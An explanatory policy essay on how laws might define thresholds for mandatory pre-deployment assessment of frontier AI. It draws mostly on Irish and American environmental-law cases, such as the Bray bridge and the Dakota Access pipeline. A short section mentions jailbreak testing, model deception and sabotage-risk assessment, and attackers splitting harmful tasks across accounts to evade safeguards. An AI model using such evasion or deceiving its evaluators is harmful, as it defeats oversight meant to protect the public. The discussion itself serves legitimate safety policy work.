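# Thresholds for mandatory pre-deployment assessment of frontier AI systems

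## What a trigger for mandatory assessment does

A pre-deployment assessment examines what an AI system can do, what risks it carries and how well its safeguards work before the system is released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the outside testing of leading systems and found that companies took part voluntarily and had considerable leverage over the terms. A law can make assessment mandatory, but it must then define which systems it covers, because nobody has the staff to examine every piece of software that contains some AI. The trigger is the condition in such a law that makes an assessment obligatory. Where the condition involves a quantity, the threshold is the level at which the trigger applies.

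Recent laws and bills target frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose AI models and their surrounding software with capabilities at or near the highest of their time. Brundage and colleagues put the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. Experts disagree about how dangerous some of these systems are, so whoever drafts a trigger must decide whether that disagreement is itself a reason to examine a system more closely. Environmental law has dealt with this question for much longer than AI law has, and it is easier to see how a trigger works with a bridge than with a language model.

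### Screening, assessment, approval, monitoring

In July 2021, Wicklow County Council in Ireland gave notice of a plan for a bridge over the River Dargle in Bray, for buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Someone had to decide whether the plan needed an environmental impact assessment, a step called screening. Screening determines only whether an assessment is required, but people often infer more than that from the result. A project may turn out harmless even if it needs an assessment, or do damage even if it doesn't.

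If the duty applies, an assessment follows. Under Ireland's *Roads Act 1993* (1993), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, competent experts write a report on the road's likely significant effects, ways to avoid or reduce the harmful ones, and the reasonable alternatives the road authority studied. In England, according to the Office for Environmental Protection, a developer can ask beforehand for an official opinion on what the assessment should cover, and public consultation follows the developer's report.

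Approval is an authority's decision to allow something that would be unlawful without it. For Irish roads, An Bord Pleanála, the national planning board, makes that decision. Section 51 of the Act, in the Law Reform Commission's text, forbids the work until the board has approved it, with or without modifications. A law can also require assessment without approval. An AI developer would then have to examine a model and report the findings, but would still decide whether to release it.

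Monitoring starts once the model has users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for adverse event reporting, in which developers and users tell a government body about harms as they occur, much as the United States collects reports of reactions to vaccines. Regulators then learn of harms they had not anticipated. The report acknowledges that people under-report even where reporting is compulsory. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for the earlier steps when anyone can download a model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

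Assessment takes time, and for a project with a deadline the delay can in practice have the effect of a refusal. The Journal's *Fears for protected species as €50m 'Celtic Tiger' bridge moves closer* describes how a project in Bray stalled after the board directed an assessment in 2024. No authority had refused permission, but the council later told Ireland's Department of Housing that the original design was no longer feasible within the lifetime of the government fund that was to help pay for it.

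### The four parts of a trigger

Every trigger has four parts: the fact that must be established, the strength of evidence the law requires, who decides, and the consequence. Irish law had two triggers that might have applied to the bridge in Bray.

A trigger can be a numerical threshold. Ireland's Roads Regulations 1994 require a full assessment for any new bridge of 100 metres or more. Only the length matters, and anyone can measure it on an engineer's drawing.

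The other trigger depends on the board's judgment. The board must direct an assessment of any other public road that it considers "likely to have significant effects on the environment". Harm must be likely, but it need not be proven. The board applies criteria from a European directive, which cover the project's characteristics, its location and the type of impact. If it doesn't have enough information to decide, it must ask the road authority for more, and it then normally has 90 days to decide. A road that meets this test must undergo the same full assessment.

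The Bray bridge had a span of 63 metres, well below the threshold. Sixty applicants asked the board to use its judgment, and in April 2022 it decided that no assessment was necessary. The High Court quashed that decision in May 2024, so the board had to start again. In *Inspector’s Report ABP-320608-24*, Gleave O'Connor then advised the board to direct an assessment, chiefly because swans were likely to collide with the bridge. The board did so, reversing its earlier decision.

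Who decides whether a trigger has been met matters as much as which fact the trigger depends on. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let the regulated companies alone determine whether the rules covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies concluded that they were out of scope, or at least did nothing to comply.

### Five kinds of trigger

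The triggers in environmental law, pathogen research and AI regulation are of five kinds, though many laws combine them.

The simplest trigger is a fixed list or number. Irish law lists motorways, which always need an assessment, and sets a numerical threshold for bridges. AI laws have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, which leaves time to prepare. But the figure doesn't measure how widely a model will spread or what people will do with it, and a threshold based on it can become outdated as methods change. Brundage and colleagues describe how early rules focused on the compute used in pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training, before two other uses of compute grew in importance: a later training stage called reinforcement learning, and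 the computation a model performs while it answers. Bommasani and colleagues would keep training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, such as how well it finds vulnerabilities in software. Bommasani and colleagues compare it to the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which laboratories check. Capability is a much more direct measure of danger than compute is. But developers can only get a result once the model exists, which is too late to affect how they trained it. It is also unclear which tests to trust, because AI researchers have not agreed on how to measure dangerous capabilities the way chemists have agreed on how to measure lead.

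An entity-based threshold depends on the developer's size, measured for example by revenue or research spending. It can exempt small firms that lack the staff to meet the requirements. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless advise against customary measures of size such as headcount. A small developer can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and the rule might cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

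The trigger can also be an official's judgment, as in Bray. An official can respond to a danger that no list foresaw. The Irish rules contain no figure for the height of a bridge, but the inspector was worried about height. The drawback is that this kind of trigger is unpredictable for the builder and everyone else.

The last kind of trigger, a dispute among experts, is unusual because it depends on how well a project is understood. It can apply even if the project is modest and its builder small. The rationale is that serious disagreement about an effect suggests nobody understands it well enough to skip the study. This trigger is open to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a project can announce a disagreement.

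Bommasani and colleagues also consider a model's impact, such as the number of its users. Nobody can count users before release, so this measure suits monitoring duties better than pre-deployment ones.

### The two errors

A trigger can require assessment of a harmless system or fail to require it for a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues call these errors false positives and false negatives, and observe that people will differ in how much of each they tolerate. Some error is unavoidable because most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts systems into only two groups.

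Suppose a regulator requires an assessment whenever some measured quantity x is at least t. Lowering t only adds systems to the group being assessed, so it cannot increase the number of dangerous systems that go unassessed or reduce the number of harmless ones that are assessed. If Ireland had set its threshold for bridges at 60 metres, the Bray bridge would have needed an assessment automatically, but so would every other bridge between 60 and 100 metres, including low, flat ones over rivers with no swans.

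Catching harmless systems this way has real drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues warn that small companies that cannot afford even a light audit may give up on a product, and a surge in demand may encourage auditors to do poor work. A lower threshold could then weaken scrutiny of the dangerous systems it was meant to catch.

Only better information eases the trade-off between missing harmful projects and assessing harmless ones. A bridge's length is a rough proxy for its effect on birds, and a trigger that also considered height, cables and nearby flocks would make fewer errors of both kinds. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025), which the law firm produced with a consultancy for Ireland's planning regulator, compares how several European countries decide which projects to assess. England, Germany and Austria set lower thresholds near sensitive sites. A full "traffic-light"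 system has an upper figure above which assessment is mandatory, a lower one below which it is unnecessary, and individual examination in between. England and France add a "safety net", which lets an authority bring a project below the lower figure into the system if it may still do significant harm. Examining every project individually would miss less, but Fieldfisher Ireland expects that a significant number of projects would then be examined unnecessarily.

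Brundage and colleagues suggest a repair in the opposite direction, letting technically knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt a system that a threshold has caught. All these repairs replace part of a numerical rule with an official's judgment. That seems an acceptable tradeoff where a missed system could do irreversible harm and an unnecessary assessment takes a few weeks. It is harder to defend where assessors are scarce and the queue is long.

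### What assessors examine in a frontier AI system

An assessment of a frontier AI system consists of capability tests, safeguard tests and a written judgment of risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors with access to non-public information have focused their capability tests on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber tasks, and also examine whether models tend to deceive. To test safeguards, assessors try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse.

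The written judgment weighs these results against the conditions of release. Anthropic wrote one on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the company's method and evidence. The judgment is the least developed part of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors have put little effort into determining whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

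Much of the concern is about misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use a system to cause harm. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools available. A model that repeats information found in library books gives little uplift, even if its answers sound alarming.

Misuse risk is harder to estimate than a physical effect. If there are n attempts at some attack in a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does harm h, then the expected harm is n × p × h. An experiment in which volunteers try a task with and without the model can show roughly how much p rises. It doesn't measure n, which depends on who wants to attack and may grow once people learn that attacks have become easier, or h, which depends on the target the attacker picks.

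For the swans in Bray, the equivalent of n is the number of flights across the river, which an observer can count from the bank. Gleave O'Connor noted that bird populations can adapt to a new structure and avoid it, though the council had offered no evidence that these swans would. Attackers adapt to get past safeguards. They probe the safeguards until one fails, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers had demonstrated this splitting method before anyone discovered it in real use. A good test result covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, so the assessor has to guess how the safeguards would handle others.

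### Controversy and opposition

Experts can disagree about guesses of that sort. A trigger based on disagreement has to distinguish scientific controversy from generic opposition. Scientific controversy is a substantial dispute, supported by evidence, about the size, nature or likelihood of an effect. Generic opposition is objection to a project that does not contest the evidence about its effects. American courts have turned a similar distinction into a legal test.

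Suppose someone objects to a model's release by saying, "The test behind the safety claim omitted tool use, and with tools the result reverses." (Tool use is a model's ability to run code, search the web or operate other software.) Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test with tools, and if the result holds, the safety claim fails in the conditions that matter. The objector's motive doesn't affect this, since a person who loathes the developer can still run a sound test. Someone who says only "I do not want this model released" has given others nothing to check. They may have excellent reasons, which a legislature or an approving authority can weigh, but their objection is not evidence of how large or how likely an effect is.

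The sixty requests in Bray raised dozens of complaints, from headlights on a residential road to the look of a tall arch among Victorian buildings, but the risk to swans decided the case. BirdWatch Ireland, a conservation charity, reported a recent count of 119 mute swans in Bray Harbour, where 90 is enough to make a site nationally important. Submissions cited other bridges that had injured swans, and the council's ecological study had not considered collisions. Gleave O'Connor added that mute swans mate for life, so a few deaths can depress breeding for years. Without scientific evidence to the contrary, she found a significant effect likely. Most of the requests mentioned the swans, but her reasoning did not depend on how many did.

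Nobody had answered this evidence, so it was not strictly a scientific controversy. It would have become one if the council had produced a study showing that swans learn to fly round such bridges. Gleave O'Connor treated the risk of flooding differently. She thought the council's flood study was flawed, but that the flaw called for a better study and did not in itself require a full assessment. A gap in the evidence for safety is a weaker reason to require an assessment than positive evidence of harm, and a trigger has to specify which of them is enough.

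The project's consultants remembered the episode differently. The Journal quotes an email to the council in which they wrote that "the emotive response to the swans won over in the end". They attributed to emotion what the inspector had treated as evidence of an effect. If a trigger depends on expert dispute, whoever decides whether it has been met needs to know enough to tell the two apart.

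## Controversy and opposition in American environmental law

American courts developed their distinction between controversy and opposition under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). The Act binds federal agencies, but it also affects many private projects, because companies need a federal permit to string a power line across a river or drill in a national forest. Before any major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", the responsible agency must write a detailed statement of the effects. The agency itself decides whether the effects are significant, and opponents who disagree must sue.

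Under NEPA, an agency may go ahead with a damaging project so long as it has followed the procedure, as Slaten explains in *We Don't Fish in Their Oil Wells* (2010). The lawsuits are therefore about how closely an agency must examine a project before it acts, although delay alone can matter a good deal to a developer, as it did in Bray.

### The short assessment and the full statement

The Council on Environmental Quality, which the Act created within the executive branch, wrote the regulations that put NEPA into practice. They required each agency to sort its actions into three classes. Some actions normally need the detailed statement, called an environmental impact statement. Routine actions with little effect, known as categorical exclusions, need no study. For the rest, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a concise public document with enough evidence to decide whether a full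 statement is needed. If it isn't, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the process ends.

Despite its name, NEPA's environmental assessment is roughly equivalent to screening in Ireland. The impact statement corresponds to the full assessment that An Bord Pleanála ordered for the Bray bridge.

An agency that writes an impact statement must publish a draft, invite comments from other agencies and the public, and respond to them in the final version. With a short assessment, it has much more freedom to decide how, or whether, to involve the public. Impact statements are also far more expensive. Slaten describes a typical one as a thousand pages long, taking years to write and costing millions of dollars. Agencies write few of them. She cites an annual count of roughly 500 impact statements, with drafts and final versions counted separately, compared with 50,000 short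 assessments that ended in a finding of no significant impact.

Under the Council's 1978 regulations, significance depended on context and intensity. Context meant the setting, such as the locality and the interests affected. Intensity meant the severity of the impact, and officials had to consider ten factors:

1. beneficial as well as harmful impacts, since an effect could be significant even if the agency thought it good on balance;
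2. effects on public health or safety;
3. unique features of the area, such as historic sites, wetlands or prime farmland;
4. the degree to which the effects were "likely to be highly controversial";
5. the degree to which the effects were highly uncertain or involved unique or unknown risks;
6. whether the action might set a precedent for later actions with significant effects;
7. whether it belonged to a group of actions that were significant only when added together;
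8. harm to listed historic places, or the loss of important scientific, cultural or historical resources;
9. harm to an endangered or threatened species or its critical habitat;
10. a threatened breach of environmental law.

The list assigned no weights to its factors. In *National Parks Conservation Association v. Semonite* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, noted that a single factor may be enough to require a full environmental impact statement.

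The fourth and fifth factors are easy to confuse, but uncertainty and dispute can occur separately. Experts can agree that nobody knows what a project will do, and two teams of experts can contradict each other while each is sure of its own answer.

### A jail and a fishing pier

The Council's 1971 guidelines already used the phrase "highly controversial," and courts soon had to decide what it meant. One early dispute concerned the Metropolitan Correction Center, a federal jail that the General Services Administration was building in a dense part of New York. The agency had concluded that the jail would not significantly affect the environment. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, considered the matter twice. ELR's *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the second decision, notes that the judges approved of how the agency had developed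 alternatives but found that it had not complied with another part of the Act. They sent the case back to the lower court.

*Hanly* became a source for the standard test the following year through another appeals court's decision, the Fourth Circuit's *Rucker v. Willis* (1973). Edward Willis planned to build a commercial fishing pier reaching 1,000 feet into the Atlantic from Bogue Bank, a strip of land off North Carolina that was about 600 feet wide at his property. He also planned another pier and a boat basin on the sheltered side. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for construction in navigable waters, notified more than 150 agencies, groups and individuals. A federal wildlife bureau asked for changes, which the Corps accepted, and no other expert agency objected. Private groups and individuals objected, but the expert agencies' comments had already rebutted most of their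 points. The Corps issued the permit without an impact statement, and neighbours sued.

The neighbours argued that the project was controversial under the 1971 guidelines because people were fighting over the piers. The court refused to equate controversy with opposition. It held that the term "controversial" applies where "a substantial dispute exists as to the size, nature or effect" of the action.

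Citing *Hanly*, it reasoned that if the prospect of a lawsuit made a project controversial, anyone willing to sue could take the decision away from the agency and force it to write a full statement, however trivial the environmental effect. Slaten quotes Judge Richard Posner, who made the same point in 1985 with a term from free speech law, the "heckler's veto", which is the power an audience would have if the authorities silenced every speaker who was shouted down.

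The neighbours' evidence was also weak. Seven similar piers already stood on Bogue Bank, but the neighbours had produced nothing to show that any of them had caused significant erosion or a breach of the bank. The court thought evidence about those piers would have been the most relevant and the easiest to get.

Judge Craven dissented. The Corps's engineer had left no written finding, so nobody could tell whether he had considered the right question, or any question. Craven also worried about cumulative effects, since an eighth pier may do little harm but enough piers would change the coast. He thought the proper test was whether a project could have a significant effect, which is a lower bar than whether it would. His objection to the missing finding applies to any trigger that an agency administers itself, because without written reasons a court has to guess whether the agency considered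 the matter or overlooked it.

### Serious doubt

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, gave the vague term "substantial dispute" a more exact meaning in a 2001 case, *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt*. In the wording Slaten quotes, a substantial dispute exists when evidence "casts serious doubt upon the reasonableness of the agency's conclusions". Opponents must raise this evidence before the agency prepares its impact statement or finding of no significant impact.

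Under this formula, objectors only have to undermine the agency's conclusion that a project won't do harm, and don't have to prove that it will. Showing that the agency miscounted the birds at a site, for example, doesn't help them if a correct count would lead to the same finding.

In *National Parks Conservation Association v. United States* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this standard strictly. Elkhorn Minerals planned to dig gravel beside Theodore Roosevelt National Park, on land where the U.S. Forest Service owned the surface but not the minerals. The National Park Service asked for a full impact statement. Wendy Ross, a park official, said that the pit would fundamentally alter the visitor experience and that the planned mitigation was inadequate. Public comments overwhelmingly opposed the mine. The National Parks Conservation Association, a non-profit,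 argued that all this amounted to a substantial dispute.

Judge Amit Mehta disagreed, holding that the Park Service's objections did not make the project highly controversial, even though they came from another federal agency. The Park Service disputed the conclusions that the Forest Service drew, but not its method for arriving at a background noise level of 50 decibels, or the surveys, made in five different years, that found no golden eagles at a nearby nest. The agency in charge must take such comments seriously but need not follow them.

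Mehta contrasted this with *Babbitt*, where the defendant, the Park Service, had too little data to establish how severe the effects would be or whether its mitigation would work. Opponents said the effects would be substantial, and the Park Service answered that their extent was unknown. "Therein lay the controversy," the Ninth Circuit wrote. On that reasoning, the fourth factor nearly merges with the fifth, because the agency's uncertainty was its side of the dispute.

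Mehta's line between data and conclusions is hard to apply in practice. The Forest Service estimated the mine's direct noise at about 65 decibels, about as loud as a normal speaking voice a metre or two away. Two experts could accept that figure and still disagree about whether that much noise spoils a national park, and no further measurement would settle the matter. Mehta acknowledged a contrary earlier decision of the same district court, in which a judge found a controversy partly because other agencies disputed the conclusions.

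### The power line at Jamestown

Three years later the same association won on the same factor, and the Park Service was again among the objectors. Dominion, a Virginia electricity company, had decided to retire two coal-fired generators because of a federal air pollution rule. In 2013 it applied to the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to build new transmission lines to make up the shortfall. One would run eight miles on seventeen steel towers, each about 250 feet tall. Four of those miles would cross the James River, through the middle of a historic district that includes Jamestown.

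The Corps relied on a study by Dominion and its consultants, which included photo simulations that superimposed the towers on the landscape. The Corps considered nearly thirty alternatives and concluded that the line would harm the historic sites, though not significantly, and that a short assessment was therefore enough.

The Corps received 50,000 submissions, many of which urged it to prepare a full statement. The court in *Semonite* relied largely on a much smaller number of them. Robert Sullivan, a specialist at the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, called the analysis "scientifically unsound" and said the Corps had confused studies of cultural resources with studies of visual resources. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, an independent federal agency, complained that the simulations did not show the towers from a wide enough range of viewpoints. The Park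 Service wrote to the Corps twenty times. It said the visual analysis did not meet Park Service standards, and it doubted that the Corps had properly examined the line's cumulative effects. Virginia's Department of Historic Resources and the Interior Secretary, Sally Jewell, also warned of damage to the landscape.

The Corps twice told Dominion to revise the simulations. According to the Advisory Council, most of the bodies the Corps had consulted found the amendments "superficial and inadequate". After the change of administration in 2017, the new Interior Secretary, Ryan Zinke, supported the project and the Corps issued the permit. The Corps described the effects as "moderate at most" and considered that the people who wanted a full statement had shown passion for the historic sites but had not raised a substantive dispute.

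The D.C. Circuit had held since 1975 that controversy requires "something more" than agitated people who are willing to go to court, and even the groups suing the Corps accepted this. Judge David Tatel, writing for the court, found that the criticisms went well beyond that. They cast substantial doubt on the Corps's methods and came from agencies responsible for the places at issue, and the Corps itself had asked for many of the criticisms.

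The first of the Corps's two answers was that Zinke's letter had in effect withdrawn the Park Service's objection, because the Park Service belongs to the Interior Department. The court replied that other bodies still objected, and it doubted that the letter responded to the criticisms of method. The underlying facts had not changed between Jewell's letter and Zinke's, so the Corps still had to confront them. Tatel added that the two secretaries' opposite views of the same facts only confirmed the controversy. This is the weakest point in the opinion, because a new administration can reverse its predecessor's position without new evidence, and such a reversal is at least as likely to reflect a political dispute as a scientific one.

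The Corps also argued that it had tried to address the concerns. The court held that the Corps had to succeed in resolving the controversy, not just try. The Corps had failed, because the comments from Sullivan, the Advisory Council and many others came after Dominion's revisions. This demanding standard for resolving controversy became central to the Standing Rock litigation over the Dakota Access pipeline.

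The court also found that the line met the factors for unique areas and for listed historic places. In March 2019 it sent the case back with instructions to vacate the permit and have the Corps write a full impact statement.

### What the courts looked for

Specific criticism mattered most. At both the gravel pit and Jamestown, the Park Service said that a project would spoil a protected landscape for visitors, but at Jamestown the objectors could also say what was wrong with the study. If a simulation leaves out important viewpoints, the agency knows what to redo, and an outsider can check whether it has done so. A prediction that a pit will fundamentally alter the visitor experience is much harder to act on or check.

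Expertise added weight to a criticism but did not always make up for vagueness. The Corps benefited in *Rucker* because expert agencies had studied the project and had no remaining objection, while in *Semonite* such agencies' objections counted heavily against it. Yet the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited an earlier ruling that declarations from numerous experts predicting significant harm are not enough by themselves. *Semonite* is less strict. Tatel gave weight to the Park Service's warnings of permanent damage as well as to the technical complaints, but the opinion does not make clear whether the warnings alone would have been enough.

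The Ninth Circuit's formula requires opponents to raise their evidence while the agency can still use it, which stops them from saving a criticism for court. The Jamestown objectors also benefited because their criticism persisted despite the agency's attempts to answer it. Once an agency has answered a criticism with a better study, that criticism is no longer much evidence of a dispute.

Finally, the criticism had to bear on the finding the agency wanted to defend. The Corps's claim that the towers would not dominate the view depended on knowing what people would see, which the disputed simulations were meant to show. The neighbours on Bogue Bank had no comparable evidence that piers erode the coast. On this factor, a court doesn't have to decide which experts are right. It can find that the Corps's critics have raised serious doubt and leave the severity of the effect to be assessed in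 the full statement.

### The argument for counting opposition

Slaten, a law student when she wrote, thinks that courts have misread the word "controversial" for decades. Her main example is a Michigan case, *Anglers of the Au Sable v. U.S. Forest Service*. An energy company wanted to drill for oil and gas beneath the Mason Tract, wild land along a river that anglers revere. The Forest Service wrote a short assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement, and anglers sued. A magistrate judge reported to the district judge that the intensity of the public comments showed the project to be highly controversial. In 2008 the district judge, David Lawson, rejected that finding because the anglers had not challenged the agency's experts, data or method. The anglers still won, because he ordered a full statement on other grounds, but Slaten objects that their opposition did very little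 to help them.

She argues that Congress meant NEPA to involve the public. People are guaranteed a chance to take part only when the agency prepares the full statement, so an agency that stops at the short assessment can shut them out just when they most want a say. The people who live with a project presumably know what it would do to their surroundings, while the deciding agency may have no environmental expertise. Lawsuits are a poor remedy because opponents must show a concrete injury before they can sue, and judges then defer to the agency.

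Slaten would revive a test that William Murray Tabb, a law professor, proposed in 1997. Its factors are the amount and quality of the opposition, whether there is a legitimate scientific debate, when the disputed information came to light, whether the agency has a reasoned plan for mitigation, and whether the dispute concerns objective effects or matters of taste, such as aesthetics. Under this test, opposition would be relevant but would not automatically compel a full statement.

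Lawson replied that counting opposition would punish agencies for candour. An agency that openly describes a project's drawbacks in a short assessment gives opponents something to protest about. If the protest then forces a full statement, the agency has a reason to disclose less next time. Slaten also reports two objections from other scholars. Cass Sunstein argues that lay judgments should play no role in policy when they rest on misunderstandings of the facts. Dorothy Bisbee points to offshore wind farms, where neighbours who dislike the look of the turbines can delay cleaner air for a whole region.

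The replies are persuasive against simply counting objectors. Fifty thousand letters show that many people care, but not how large an effect is. Such concern is a good reason to hold a public hearing, and the Council's regulations treated it as one. Slaten's argument is stronger where the effect falls on the objectors themselves. If anglers say that drilling noise will drive them off a river, they are giving evidence about recreation. Lawson used the comments this way elsewhere in his opinion, taking them to suggest that the harm to recreation and tourism could be substantial.

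The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a position between these two in its 2015 NEPA procedures, Order 1050.1F. An action was "highly controversial on environmental grounds" if there was a substantial dispute, involving reasonable disagreement, over the degree, extent or nature of its environmental impacts or over its risk of causing environmental harm. Opposition alone was not enough, but officials were to consider environmental opposition from government agencies, tribes or a substantial number of the people affected when deciding whether reasonable disagreement existed. The FAA replaced the order with Order 1050.1G in 2025.

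## The Dakota Access pipeline and the decline of the controversy test

In January 2021, the D.C. Circuit applied *Semonite*, its decision on the Jamestown power line, to an oil pipeline that had been running for more than three years. Judge Tatel again wrote the opinion, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021). The Dakota Access pipeline carries crude oil about 1,200 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, half a mile north of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The Corps created the lake in 1958 by damming the river, which flooded 56,000 acres of the reservation. More than 4,200 people there now drink the lake's water. The federal government owns the land at the crossing, so the pipeline company, Dakota Access, needed an easement from the Corps.

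Dakota Access drafted the short assessment itself, with input from the Corps, as the regulations allowed. The Interior Department asked for a full impact statement. The Environmental Protection Agency agreed that a spill was unlikely but warned that one could do significant harm to the water. In July 2016, the Corps found that the crossing would have no significant impact, given safeguards such as drilling deep beneath the lake. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued. In January 2017, the Army announced that it would prepare a full statement, but a new administration took office two days later and reversed that decision. The Corps granted the easement in February, and oil began to flow that year.

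Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington ruled in June 2017 that the Corps had mostly complied with NEPA but had not dealt with several expert criticisms. He sent the case back to the Corps but left the easement in place, because he thought the Corps might well be able to justify its finding. The Corps reached the same conclusion. By the time the parties returned to court, the D.C. Circuit had decided *Semonite*. Boasberg (2020) applied it in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* and ordered a full environmental impact statement. He held that the experts' criticisms counted towards controversy but the large protests at the lake did not. He discussed four of the many disputes, and Tatel discussed the same four on appeal.

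### The four disputes

Computers monitor the pipeline's flow and pressure to detect leaks. The tribes' experts cited a 2012 study by the federal pipeline safety regulator, in which systems of this type detected 20 percent of leaks. They added that the system was not designed to detect leaks of 1 percent of the flow or less. At 600,000 barrels a day, up to 6,000 barrels could escape daily without setting off an alarm.

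The Corps never addressed the 2012 study. It responded instead to a remark by Accufacts, a consultancy working for Standing Rock, that the study matched what Accufacts had found in forty years of investigating pipeline failures. The Corps replied that data from forty years ago overstated the risk of a modern pipeline, but Accufacts had said that its recent investigations fitted the study especially well. The Corps also said that a slow leak would eventually show up as an imbalance between the meters at either end of the pipeline. The tribes could point to a 2016 leak in which the same operator lost 8,600 barrels over 12 days while its meters showed such an imbalance. At the hearing, the Corps could give "no particular reason" for leaving slow leaks out of its spill model.

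Boasberg took the 2012 study to show that the monitoring failed 80 percent of the time. On appeal, Tatel agreed with the Corps that this was a misreading. In 80 percent of the incidents where a working system was in use, something or someone else had noticed the leak first. Tatel still thought this cast serious doubt on the Corps's claim that the system would detect a rupture within seconds, particularly because a passer-by is unlikely to spot oil leaking from a pipe deep underground. Boasberg also converted 6,000 barrels into 25,200 gallons instead of 252,000. Neither mistake changed the result, but both are reasons to be cautious about letting a judge without technical training decide whether a technical criticism has merit.

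Standing Rock and the Corps disagreed over whether the risk analysis should include the operator's own safety record. The Corps had used figures for the whole industry. Donald Holmstrom, a lawyer and accident investigator working for Standing Rock, reported that the operator, Sunoco, had 276 incidents from 2006 to 2016, which he called one of the worse records in the industry. He argued that a valid risk analysis would take this history into account. The Corps answered that 70 percent of the incidents were minor and had stayed on the operator's property. That left about 80 spills that had not, and the Corps didn't explain why the analysis should ignore the operator's record.

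Dakota Access said that Sunoco's spills per mile were in line with the industry average, but Tatel found that the evidence suggested a higher rate. The Corps put the industry rate at 0.953 accidents per 1,000 miles of onshore crude oil line in 2016 and 0.848 in 2017. Dakota Access's expert put the rate for Sunoco's parent company at 1.42 reportable incidents per 1,000 miles, even after a large improvement. The two rates may not cover quite the same events, so the comparison is rough. Tatel's main point was about how far courts should defer to agencies. He wrote that it would be strange for a court to let aviation officials renew the certificate of an airline with a terrible safety record because airlines are safe on average.

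The lake freezes in winter. An engineer for the Oglala Sioux Tribe, which draws water from the same river, explained that winter would slow a clean-up because workers in heavy clothing move slowly and need more breaks, the days are short, and ice hides pockets of oil and then shifts them. He wanted the Corps to estimate how much longer the work would take. The Corps replied that ice has mixed effects, since it also traps oil near the leak, and that it had ordered the operator to hold winter exercises. Boasberg noted that the company's own modelling gave little support to the Corps's claim about ice. When the modellers assumed complete ice cover, the ice prevented evaporation and more oil dissolved into the water than in any other scenario.

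The Corps also complained that its critics had not proposed a method for calculating the effect of winter, but Tatel held that they didn't have to. The Corps had neither compared the time that ice would save with the time it would add, nor considered the question and concluded that nobody could do the calculation. He would have given the comparison substantial deference, and even the conclusion that it couldn't be done might have been enough.

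The largest dispute was over the worst-case discharge, the most oil that could escape before the operator stopped the flow. The pipeline regulator's formula is:

worst-case discharge = (release time + shutdown time) × flow rate + drainage

Release time is how long oil escapes before anyone detects the leak, and drainage is the oil that runs out of the affected section after shutdown. Every input is supposed to be a maximum. The Corps allowed 9 minutes to detect a rupture and stop the pumps, and 3.9 minutes to close the valves. It said one of the 9 minutes was for detection, although it said elsewhere that detection could take up to three. Holmstrom objected that these times were a best case, in which every person reacts correctly and every valve works. Other experts thought hours were more realistic, and one submission recommended eight hours.

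The choice matters because, at 600,000 barrels a day, about 5,400 barrels flow through the pipe in 12.9 minutes and 200,000 in eight hours. Eight hours may be too pessimistic for a complete rupture, since the long leaks Tatel described were slow and so harder to notice. But the Corps had not argued for a figure in between. It said it did not have to calculate a worst case at all, and that it had been cautious in another respect by modeling the pipe as if it lay directly on the water instead of under 92 feet of earth. Tatel replied that the Corps had relied on the calculation throughout its analysis and so had to defend it. The Corps had also never shown that one cautious assumption made up for the optimistic ones.

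The Corps also argued more generally that a spill was too unlikely for any of this to matter. Tatel replied that the low estimate of the risk depended on the disputed data, and that an agency must consider both the probability and the severity of a harm. It can disregard a grave harm only if the probability is remote and speculative, or if probability and harm together are sufficiently small. No government approves a nuclear plant that it thinks has a real prospect of catastrophic failure, so an exemption for all unlikely disasters would free many of the most dangerous projects from the full statement.

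### Resolving a criticism

Under the rule that follows from these four disputes, an agency must resolve a serious criticism, not just respond to it. The agency need not convince its critics, but it must convince the court that it has, in Tatel's words, "materially addressed and resolved serious objections to its analysis".

The Corps argued that *Semonite* applied only to criticism from disinterested public officials, and this criticism came from the tribes and their consultants. Tatel rejected the distinction because the tribes are sovereign nations with some responsibility for the lake and its resources. He considered them at least the equals of the state agency and conservation groups whose views had counted in *Semonite*. Boasberg added that Standing Rock's water, wildlife and emergency departments had helped to write its main report. An interest in the outcome therefore doesn't disqualify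 a critic, which is sensible if the criticism is specific enough to check.

The controversy test raises the question of when a dispute ends. Dakota Access wanted Boasberg to consider only the criticisms made before the easement and the Corps's new modelling, and to exclude the tribes' replies to that modelling, which would have given the agency the last word. Boasberg refused, partly because both the Corps and the company were relying on the Corps's answers to the later comments. He conceded that an opponent of such a large project can easily find fault with many of the conclusions about it. But he said that these critics had found serious gaps in crucial parts of the analysis, and that the Corps had not filled any of them.

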